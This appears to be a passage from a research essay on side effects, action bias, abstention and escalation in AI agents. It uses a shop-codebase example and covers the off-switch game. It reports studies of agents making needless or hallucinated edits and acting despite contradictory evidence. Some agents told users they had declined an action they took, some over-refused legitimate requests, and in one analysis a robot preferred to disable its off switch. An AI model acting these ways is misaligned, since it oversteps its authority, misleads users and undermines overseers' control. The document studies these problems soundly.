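Unlike an impact penalty, this method can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. In one test, a toy train ran on batteries, and the robot's only stated task was to stand by a door. Only one of the two batteries available earlier remained, and the train was still running. From this, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it put in the last battery when the train needed it. Robots with impact penalties treated using a battery as damage and let the train stop. In another test, a robot penalized for every difference from the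 starting state immediately broke a moving train to keep it in the same place.

The argument fails for things nobody had occasion to disturb. Shah and colleagues placed a vase far from any path Alice would have taken and gave the robot her starting position. The robot learned nothing from the unbroken vase and walked through it. The argument also fails for things people value but did not bring about. Their example is oxygen in the atmosphere.

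The shop's credentials file hasn't changed in two years, but that is weak evidence that anyone wants it kept as it is. If developers open that folder every week and always leave the file alone, they probably have a reason. But if nobody has looked there since 2024, the file's survival doesn't show that anyone chose to keep it.

The argument is weaker still for faults. The date bug was part of the existing state of the shop, and the developer plainly did not want it. Shah and colleagues found that assuming a longer history strengthens conclusions about what to avoid but weakens conclusions about what to do. If Alice collected only two apples over a very long time, the robot infers that she does not care much about them. By the same reasoning, an agent could decide that nobody minds a test that has failed for months, when in fact nobody has noticed it.

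Inferred preferences can also conflict with the request, because they usually favor keeping things as they are while the task requires a change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to ask Alice about the conflict. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), extends the method to simulated robots with more complex movements and acknowledges that the state of the world cannot fully replace other information about the goal.

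### Larger worlds

The worlds in these tests have at most a few dozen squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect the reward. The damage score compares the green patterns at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

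They trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. These are the averages on boards where nothing moves by itself, each as a share of the maximum:

| Task | λ | Work done | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| Build patterns | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| Build patterns | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% |
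| Remove patterns | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 53% | 10% |

Agents with a higher penalty did less damage largely because they did less work. On boards with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random, the penalty caused interference like that on the sushi belt. When agents had to remove patterns there, a λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because agents destroyed the spawners to keep the board unchanged. When agents only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut their success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

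Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a program derived from random exploration. On boards with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. The results were weaker in two tasks where nothing moved by itself. The agent prevented only about a quarter of the damage in one, and 37% in the other, where it also earned less reward. An agent with the simple starting-state penalty prevented more damage in both tasks, but it also earned less reward.

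A careful agent therefore does not always have to do less work. But the researchers tested agents on their training boards, and the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Language-model agents such as Claude Code do not normally compute any of these penalties. Nobody can list every state that a shop's servers might be in, let alone work out how easily an agent could get from each state to every other. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a different penalty that companies often use in training to keep a model's behavior close to that of an earlier version. This penalty discourages behavior that would be unusual for the earlier version, whatever its effect on the world. If the earlier version readily deleted old files, the newer one can do the same without being penalized.

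Recent work has mostly tested for side effects or blocked them from outside the model. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. A language model repeatedly rewords a harmless instruction, learning from each failed attempt, until the agent does something harmful that the user would not have expected. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by evaluating finished models, and it examines training instead. It also describes POLAR, a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Because such a guard forbids these actions instead of penalizing them, it could also stop an agent from deleting a file that the user wants gone.

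*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces auxiliary goals with other evaluators' scores and compares each action with deferring or doing nothing.

In everyday software work, a project's existing tests act much like the theory's auxiliary goals, since each one checks that the code can still do something unrelated to the current task. SWE-bench Verified uses them this way. Its score also ignores faults like the shop's broken shipping test, so an agent loses no points for leaving them unfixed.

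The overreach benchmarks that compare a folder before and after a run use the starting state as their baseline. That works in a test folder that only the agent can change. In a shared repository, the same comparison would count colleagues' changes as the agent's own, so a monitoring tool would have to record who made each change.

A written rule to minimize side effects, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, leaves the model to judge what baseline to compare against, how to measure the difference, and how much weight to give it. For the image library, the baseline matters most. If the baseline is a shop the agent never touched, upgrading the library is a side effect and saying nothing counts as harmless. But saying nothing departs from the baseline if that baseline is what a conscientious programmer would do after noticing the hole.

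The programmer is the better baseline for an agent at work, for the same reason that following the road is a better baseline for a driver than letting go of the wheel. The baseline also depends on the job. A programmer who came to fix a date would mention the security hole and probably leave the upgrade to someone else, but we would expect a programmer responsible for the shop's software security to install it.

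## When the right change is no change

A conscientious programmer often looks into a reported problem and leaves the code as it is. An agent can have several grounds for this kind of abstention:

- Someone has already solved the problem. If a colleague corrected the date parser yesterday, a report that arrives today is out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.
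- There is no problem. An American customer might complain that the shop reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April, which is exactly what the developer wants. Maintainers usually close such a report as "invalid" or "works as designed".
- The problem belongs to someone else. If the importer crashes because of a fault in an outside library, the library's maintainers should repair it.
- Fixing the problem would cost more than living with it. Maintainers close these reports as "won't fix".

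Marking a real fault "won't fix" can be the right decision. Suppose one order in 10,000 shows the wrong thumbnail on its receipt. A shop with 20,000 orders a year would send two such receipts, and if each leads to a complaint that takes ten minutes to answer, the fault takes up 20 minutes a year. If a repair takes an hour to review, it would need three years to save that much time, even if an agent wrote it in seconds.

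Agents may not share maintainers' sense of what is worth fixing. *PROBE*, a 2026 comparison of the bugs that agents find with those that maintainers fix, found that most of the additional bugs that agents reported were valid. But agents reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers concentrated on inputs and errors that the code's public functions handled incompletely. Maintainers may have missed some of the bugs that agents found, so the difference doesn't prove that those bugs deserved a "won't fix".

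An agent can also mistake a mismatch between instructions and code for a fault in the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what happens when a project's standing instructions are out of date. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code prevented every such rewrite. Claude Code made no such rewrites with or without that sentence.

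### Bugs that no longer exist

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the clearest case for changing nothing, a bug that someone has already fixed. Their benchmark, FixedBench, takes 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applies the human fix before the agent starts. The agent receives the original bug report, a working setup and the project's history, whose latest entry is the fix. It passes if it leaves the code alone, though it may add tests.

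The range of 35 to 65% needless patches comes from five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B). In an earlier blog post, ETH SRI, the Zurich research group behind the benchmark, reported similar results for nine models on a different set of 235 tasks. No model abstained significantly more than half the time. In one run, GLM-5 found that the bug was gone, then hallucinated another bug in unrelated code and changed that code instead.

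Gloaguen and colleagues use the term "action bias" for this tendency to act when inaction would be right. They had an AI judge label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. Of the runs with needless edits, 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that the report hadn't described, and 47.1% included an edit that had no effect on the program's behavior. In about a quarter, the agent recognized that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway. These shares are rough because the judge's labels didn't always match human labels.

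Runs that ended in abstention differed early on from runs with needless edits. The agent checked the project's history in 63.8% of them, compared with 31.4% of the runs with needless edits, and more often tried to reproduce the bug before editing. It also added a test more often, which is a harmless way for an agent inclined to act to do something.

### Four prompts

The researchers then varied the prompt. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

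| Prompt | What it adds to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it isn't there, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking only for reproduction did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Yet Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone almost as often under that prompt (79.5% of runs) as under the last prompt (81.0%). Its behavior changed because it was told that reporting the bug's absence would count as doing the job. This fits the researchers' suspicion that training has mostly rewarded models for producing patches.

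Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its abstention rate only from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the margin of error. Better evidence made agents somewhat more likely to abstain. When the project already contained a test for the fixed bug, Sonnet abstained in 72.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 70.0%. When the agents had no project history and had to install the software themselves, the rates fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding the abstain-or-fix prompt raised them to 72.9% and 85.0%.

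The abstain-or-fix prompt did not stop agents from repairing real bugs in untouched code, but it did make them more likely to leave half-fixed bugs alone. For 150 tasks, the researchers applied a failed patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the code still needed work. With the plain bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

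The prompt prevented fewer repairs than those figures suggest, because most of the edits it suppressed would have failed anyway. The share of half-fixed bugs that Sonnet repaired fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 5.3% to 2.9%, but either drop could be due to chance. Starting from a failed patch reduced repairs far more than the prompt did, since Sonnet solved 27.3% of the same tasks when it started from untouched code. Still, if an agent wrongly reports that a bug is gone, a developer may close the ticket and end the search for it.

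*Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), a blog post, blames the instructions for the failures in ETH SRI's tests. The prompt results partly support this, and a developer only has to add the extra sentence to an agent's standing instructions once. ETH SRI answers that an agent that needs such reminders needs close supervision, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Judging by the half-fixed bugs, the sentence also made agents more willing to hold back but no better at telling repaired code from broken code.

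### Acting and abstaining on matched tasks

Action bias also appears outside coding. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a group coordination game in which people changed their answers less and less as the rounds went on. Language models often began by changing nearly every answer and generally kept changing them much more than people did, even when keeping the same answers could have helped the group.

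*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests restraint in 42 simulated work environments, with tools for jobs such as booking travel and sending payments. It defines "abstention" more broadly than FixedBench does. An agent abstains if it refuses or asks for clarification without taking the critical action, but not if it stops silently.

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act. The other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability p on each task would get both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

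Across 17 models, mean accuracy was 80.6% when the right choice was to act and 59.1% when it was to abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.1 points of it. Gemini was correct in 90.5% of the cases where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have abstained. Opus was the only model that did better on abstaining (79.0%) than on acting (76.5%).

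Skill at a task did not make models more restrained. A model that completed the version of a task that called for action was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the paired version that called for none. Models were also no more careful when an action would change something. Among pairs where they completed the action version, they correctly abstained on the other in 57.2% of cases when the job was to change something and 58.6% when it was only to report.

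Agents recognized a missing or inadequate tool fairly well, with a paired score of 67%, but scored only 28% when the evidence conflicted. In 74% of the failures where the reason to abstain emerged during the work, agents had already seen that reason in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

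The failures also differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they withheld the action but never said so clearly, which leaves the user uninformed. In 19.7%, they took the action without objecting. The rarest failure, at 2.6%, is probably the worst, because the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined.

### Newer models and too much restraint

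Later models still seem to have this problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) included a condition in which the reported bug was absent. Eight models responded correctly in only 10.7% of 812 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and GPT-5.6 Terra did in 6.9% of its runs. Sol had usually seen the evidence, since in 65.7% of its runs it successfully ran code related to the report before changing anything.

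These rates look much worse than FixedBench's, but the scoring is stricter. An agent had to submit an empty patch and state that the bug wasn't there, whereas FixedBench allows new tests and requires no explanation. The best result, 30.4%, came from Qwen3-Coder 30B, which was the weakest of the eight at repairing real bugs.

Over-abstention is the opposite error, holding back when action is right. In a recent example, the GPT-6.2 configurations in *DEPUTYBENCH* turned down about a third or more of legitimate requests. A change in instructions can sharply increase this error. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and then the same tasks with a false warning added. With its usual prompt, Gemini 3 Flash completed the ordinary task but gave up on the version with the warning in 9.8% of 51 pairs. A prompt that put caution first raised this to 86.3%. The model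 still completed 96% of the ordinary tasks, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model had the strongest tendency to act of all 17 models.

Requiring an agent to gather evidence before an edit seems more promising than urging it to be cautious in general. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a layer that sits between the agent and the code. The layer lists what the agent should have looked at before each kind of edit and postpones the edit until the agent has done so. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of tasks solved by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. Those tasks all contained real bugs, so the result shows that the delay doesn't prevent useful work but leaves open whether it would stop an agent from making needless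 edits.

### Answering for a problem left unfixed

Doing nothing about a bug that no longer exists harms nobody, but customers may suffer if the security hole in the shop's image library stays open. Philosophers dispute whether an AI model can be morally responsible. Developers still have to decide which omissions count as failures when they build and test agents, and the people who deploy an agent may have to answer for what it ignored.

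In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels argued that letting harm happen can be as bad as causing it. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones sets out to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, even though he did nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent that sees a security hole it could easily close and says nothing has little excuse if an attacker uses it.

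People often judge harmful actions as worse than equally harmful omissions, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *CogBias* (2026) notes that experiments in 1992 distinguished it from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. Both tendencies would favor leaving the library alone. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people, though that research used only 13 pairs of scenarios. A model might therefore judge omissions leniently when asked for its opinion but still edit too readily when it has tools.

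Smith and Jones, in Rachels's two cases, have the same motive, knowledge and power over the outcome. They differ only in that Smith does the harm and Jones allows it. An agent that upgrades the library and one that leaves it alone are rarely so similar.

One difference is authority, because the library belongs to the shop and the developer may have kept the old version because the new one garbles product photos. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a check that blocks an agent's action when the agent lacks information, verification or authority, and calls instead for a question, another check or a handoff. Lack of authority is a strong reason not to install the upgrade unasked, but the agent can still mention the security hole. The reason is weaker when customers' personal data is at stake, since the developer is less free to risk that than the shop's income.

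Uncertainty is also a reason not to act. The shop's code may never call the vulnerable part of the library, and the upgrade may break something. But an agent can still say "this may affect you" without being sure.

The weakest excuse for not reporting a security hole is that somebody else could deal with it. The developer, a colleague or an automatic scanner might well spot the hole, which lowers the chance that silence leads to harm, but everyone who notices it can reason the same way. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If a company runs a hundred agent sessions a month, every one of those agents could leave the hole for another to report.

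When an agent leaves a problem unfixed, it can meet most of its duty by telling someone who can act. A report takes a sentence or two, leaves the decision with the person entitled to make it, and doesn't require certainty. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics sets a similar standard for human professionals. They should report signs of risk that might result in harm, but only after assessing them carefully, because misguided reports can be harmful too.

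*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, doesn't penalize agents for extra fixes, partly because people can rank or filter the bugs a model suggests but can do nothing with bugs it never identifies. That is a better argument for reporting extra bugs than for fixing them. Even reporting has a drawback, because a developer who receives many false alarms may stop reading them. In *PROBE*, a panel of AI judges considered only 64 to 73% of the bugs found by three of the models to be valid.

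### The security hole, with and without an owner

If the developer will read the agent's closing message tomorrow, the agent should finish the date fix and use that message to report the vulnerability. It should name the library, the vulnerability and the version that fixes it, say whether the shop seems to use the vulnerable part, and offer to do the upgrade. If the developer declines, the agent has met its responsibility. If the agent says nothing and an attacker gets in, the omission is a serious failure, because a one-sentence warning could have prevented the damage.

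Now suppose that nobody will read the message for months. Let p be the chance of an attack on any one day and h the harm it would do. Let q be the chance that the upgrade breaks the shop and c the cost if it does. When p is small, waiting T days is cheaper than upgrading at once as long as

p × T × h < q × c, or T < (q × c)/(p × h).

In an invented but plausible example, an attack would cost $20,000 and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each day, so waiting costs $10 a day on average. Upgrading has a 5% chance of causing $2,000 of trouble, so it costs $100 on average, and waiting is cheaper for the first ten days. If nobody looks at the problem for 60 days, waiting costs about $600, and the argument that omission is as bad as action becomes much stronger.

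Even so, the agent does not have the authority to install the upgrade based on this calculation. The calculation rests on the agent's own estimates, and agents that invent bugs in working code can also overestimate a danger. The agent can usually still do something useful without installing the upgrade. If its instructions allow, it can write to another contact, such as the shop's owner or hosting company. If the shop's habits permit, it can prepare the upgrade as a pull request and run the tests, so that whoever eventually reviews it can approve it in minutes.

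The hardest case is an attack already in progress when the agent has nobody to alert. A narrow, easily reversed step, such as switching off image uploads, is then far easier to defend than doing nothing, but a strict scope rule like OpenAI's from 2025 would still forbid it unless someone had agreed to it beforehand. Following the rule would sometimes allow real harm. Much of the responsibility would lie with the people who left the agent running with nobody to receive its warnings, since they could have named a contact or authorized in advance any security upgrade that passes the tests.

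## When to ask or hand over

An agent that asks before acting avoids some mistakes but takes up someone's time. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the user is to want the action, how much harm a mistake would do and how disruptive the question would be. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies this reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

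### Two thresholds

Let p be the chance that the user wants the action. Compared with leaving things alone, acting gains B if the user wants it and loses L if the user does not. On average, acting is worth

pB − (1 − p)L,

which is better than leaving things alone when p > L/(L + B).

Now suppose that asking the user whether to act lowers the payoff by k, and that the user always answers correctly. The agent then acts only if the user says yes, so asking is worth pB − k on average. Asking is better than leaving the problem unfixed when p > k/B, and better than acting without asking when p < 1 − k/L.

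The developer's request leaves it unclear whether the agent should also fix the shop's second date parser, and with it the monthly reports. Suppose a welcome fix gains 10 points and asking a question loses 2. If the reports go straight to the tax office tonight, an unwanted change might lose 90. If the agent can't ask, it should make the fix only when p, the probability that the fix is welcome, is above 0.9. If it can ask, it should leave the parser alone when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and about 0.98, and make the fix when p is higher.

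If the agent can instead put the change in a separate patch that the developer can easily undo, the harm from an unwanted change might be only 3. The agent should then ask only between 0.2 and 0.33, and act above that. The table gives the average value of each choice.

| Chance that the developer wants the fix | Leave | Ask | Act, if a mistake costs 90 | Act, if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
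| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −80 | −1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −60 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | −20 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 9.35 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 7.9 | 9 | 9.87 |

An agent that is 70% sure should ask in the first case and act in the second, even though it knows just as much about what the developer wants in both. Making an action easy to undo can therefore remove the need to ask. If a mistake lost less than 2.5 points, it would never be worth losing two points to ask. The lower threshold stays at 0.2 in both cases because it depends only on the points lost by asking and the value of the fix.

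Being able to reverse a change quickly limits the loss only if somebody notices the change. If the agent corrects the reports without mentioning it and the accountant finds out three months later, the loss will be far more than 3 points, even though reversing the patch takes seconds. As with the security upgrade, a favorable calculation doesn't authorize the agent to act.

The threshold for acting also changes with the user's situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when a user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, while a user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers it. An agent can also do part of a job and leave the rest to the user. When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week and let the user choose.

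### When the person can be wrong

The upper threshold matches a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, a system should decline to classify a character if the probability of its best guess is below 1 − k/L, where k is the loss from declining and L is the loss from an error. The system has to deal with every character, so Chow's rule has no lower threshold for leaving a problem alone.

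Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Researchers on "learning to defer" also consider the mistakes of the person who receives it. Suppose a wrong decision costs L whoever makes it, the agent would be right with probability p and the person with probability q. Deciding alone costs (1 − p)L on average and handing over costs k + (1 − q)L, so the agent should hand over when

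p < q − k/L.

With L = 90 and k = 2, an agent should consult a person who is always right whenever it is less than 98% sure. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 78%, so an agent that is 85% sure should decide alone if it has the authority.

When deciding whether to ask someone, an agent should consider how accurate that person is likely to be on the case at hand. For example, a developer may know almost everything about a shop's systems and still not know whether a forgotten overnight job reads an old credentials file. Asking the developer then takes time and may produce a confident guess. The agent would do better to first ask whoever set up the overnight jobs, or search the code for references to the file.

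### The off-switch game

If a question cost nothing and always got the right answer, the two thresholds would be 0 and 1, so an agent with any doubt should ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a more general version of this. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed when U is at least zero and switches it off otherwise. Compared with the best of the other two options, waiting gains

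Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is uncertain about what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the result with an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5.

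The half-point advantage of asking in the second case disappears easily. If asking the question lowers the value by 2 points, the assistant should still ask in the first case but not in the second. Neth also considers an assistant that might mishear the answer. In the second case, a 2% chance of mistaking yes for no, or no for yes, reduces the value of asking to about 39.7, so the assistant should book without asking. Neth's other objection is that an agent may not value information at all. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent built on one of them may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

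Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that people make mistakes. A car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to let the robot proceed as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The car has little doubt about what to do (σ² is small), and the toddler's choices barely depend on whether the car is driving well (π′ is near zero), so waiting for the toddler does more harm than good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers other kinds of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human is imperfect, deferring can be the robot's best choice only if the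 robot is uncertain.

A designer could make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful. They also found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is usually very large for a coding agent.

The human may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a script that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs for running the script:

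| | Script for version 1.0 | Script for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "may I run the script?" without saying which script it has, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older script without asking and asks only about the newer one, which can crash the computer. If the assistant says which script it has, the person can approve the two combinations that work and refuse the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can safely make all the decisions. They also show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less.

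An agent has reason to include its evidence when it asks a question. If it asks only "May I delete this file?", the developer has to guess. The developer can answer much better if the agent adds that nothing in the repository mentions the file and that nobody has changed it for two years.

The game also lasts only one round. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the robot plays 100 rounds and can choose between a harmful action and a useful one. It proposes the harmful one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the action was bad, but it stays on because it can propose something better in the next round. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this by letting the human reject a proposal without ending the game. The post also describes a household robot that would never do anything unwelcome but would be practically useless, because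 it asks before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion.

Perhaps the most serious objection, which Ryan Carey made in a reply to the off-switch game, is that the robot's beliefs may be wrong. If it is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, it may treat your request for chocolate as a mistake. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote in its announcement of the reply, *New paper*, that it is important to consider systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a further condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated themselves. If the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

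These objections matter much less for ordinary questions than for the off switch. An agent that searches the code before asking about the credentials file is also using another source of information, and the developer will be grateful. When a mistake can be repaired, it is reasonable for the agent to decide whether to ask by weighing the downsides of each choice. But a command to stop should work even if the agent has calculated that it should continue, because that calculation may be wrong.

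### How models decide when to escalate

To use these thresholds, an agent must estimate its chance of being right accurately and weigh that estimate against the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on both. The main tasks were predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

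In most runs, the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The researchers varied that figure and treated the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. If the penalty is k for escalating and L for an error, the best threshold is 1 − k/L, as in Chow's rule.

The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini, through 91% for GPT-5-nano, to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so those last two would tend to escalate even when they were certain to be right. If the models weighed errors against questions correctly, GPT-5-mini's threshold would mean it treated an error as about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano's would mean about 11 times as bad. Nobody had told either model how bad an error was. Model size did not predict willingness to escalate, since the larger model was more willing in one family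 and less willing in another.

The researchers left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% versus 78%), but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments. Confidence and caution also varied separately, as Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated often.

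The researchers then treated an error as four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. They measured how often two of the models made the right choice.

| Model | Basic prompt | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

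Training worked even better. After learning from examples that worked out the expected cost step by step, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data, but only when the prompt stated its accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score on two tasks fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, it fell to between 48% and 68%. The training taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate its own accuracy, and an agent in a real codebase is rarely given that figure. The models tested are also much less capable than today's best, whose thresholds may be different.

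### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent can also escalate to a stronger model, which costs money and computing time instead of a person's attention. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes a small model that can hand a task over partway through. At step t of T, the model estimates its chance b of finishing correctly. If its only alternative is to finish the task itself, it should hand over when

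b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over and κ is the cost of each further step. This is the learning-to-defer rule with an added term for the work that the small model saves by giving up now.

The small model can also take one more step before deciding whether to hand over. Shaikh therefore treats the choice as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting has value because the next step may show whether the work is going well. In a simulation with 40 steps, the simple rule led the model to hand over 62% of tasks at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. Under the optimal schedule, the model waited for more evidence and handed over only 40% of tasks. This raised accuracy to 96.0% and used less computation.

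Either way, a decision is only as good as the estimate behind it. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold in the formula, the extra cost caused by a wrong estimate b̂ is at most

L × E[|b̂ − b|].

If a mistake costs 90 and the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the extra cost could be as much as 4.5, which is more than two of the shop's questions cost. The most damaging errors come from a model that is confident and wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed over only 37% of tasks, down from 47%, even though it needed more help.

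Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short Python problems with two Qwen models. The small model alone solved 62.3%. When it handed over to the larger one as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, the pair solved 74.7%. The pair also generated slightly less text than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned attempts that seemed likely to fail. The saving in money would be smaller, since text from the larger model costs more. The test covered only one pair of models and used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how well the optimal schedule works in practice.

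The larger model solved 80.9% of all the problems but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model failed. An agent that judged its helper by the overall figure would overestimate how often handing over would work, because the problems it finds hard are often hard for the helper too. They may also be hard for a developer.

### What questions cost

A question takes time to answer, interrupts whatever the person was doing, and may leave the agent waiting. LookOut reduced this disruption by timing its offers of help. Users spent longer on long messages before they wanted help with the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If a user ignored a question, it apologized and went away. A coding agent can similarly collect small questions into one message.

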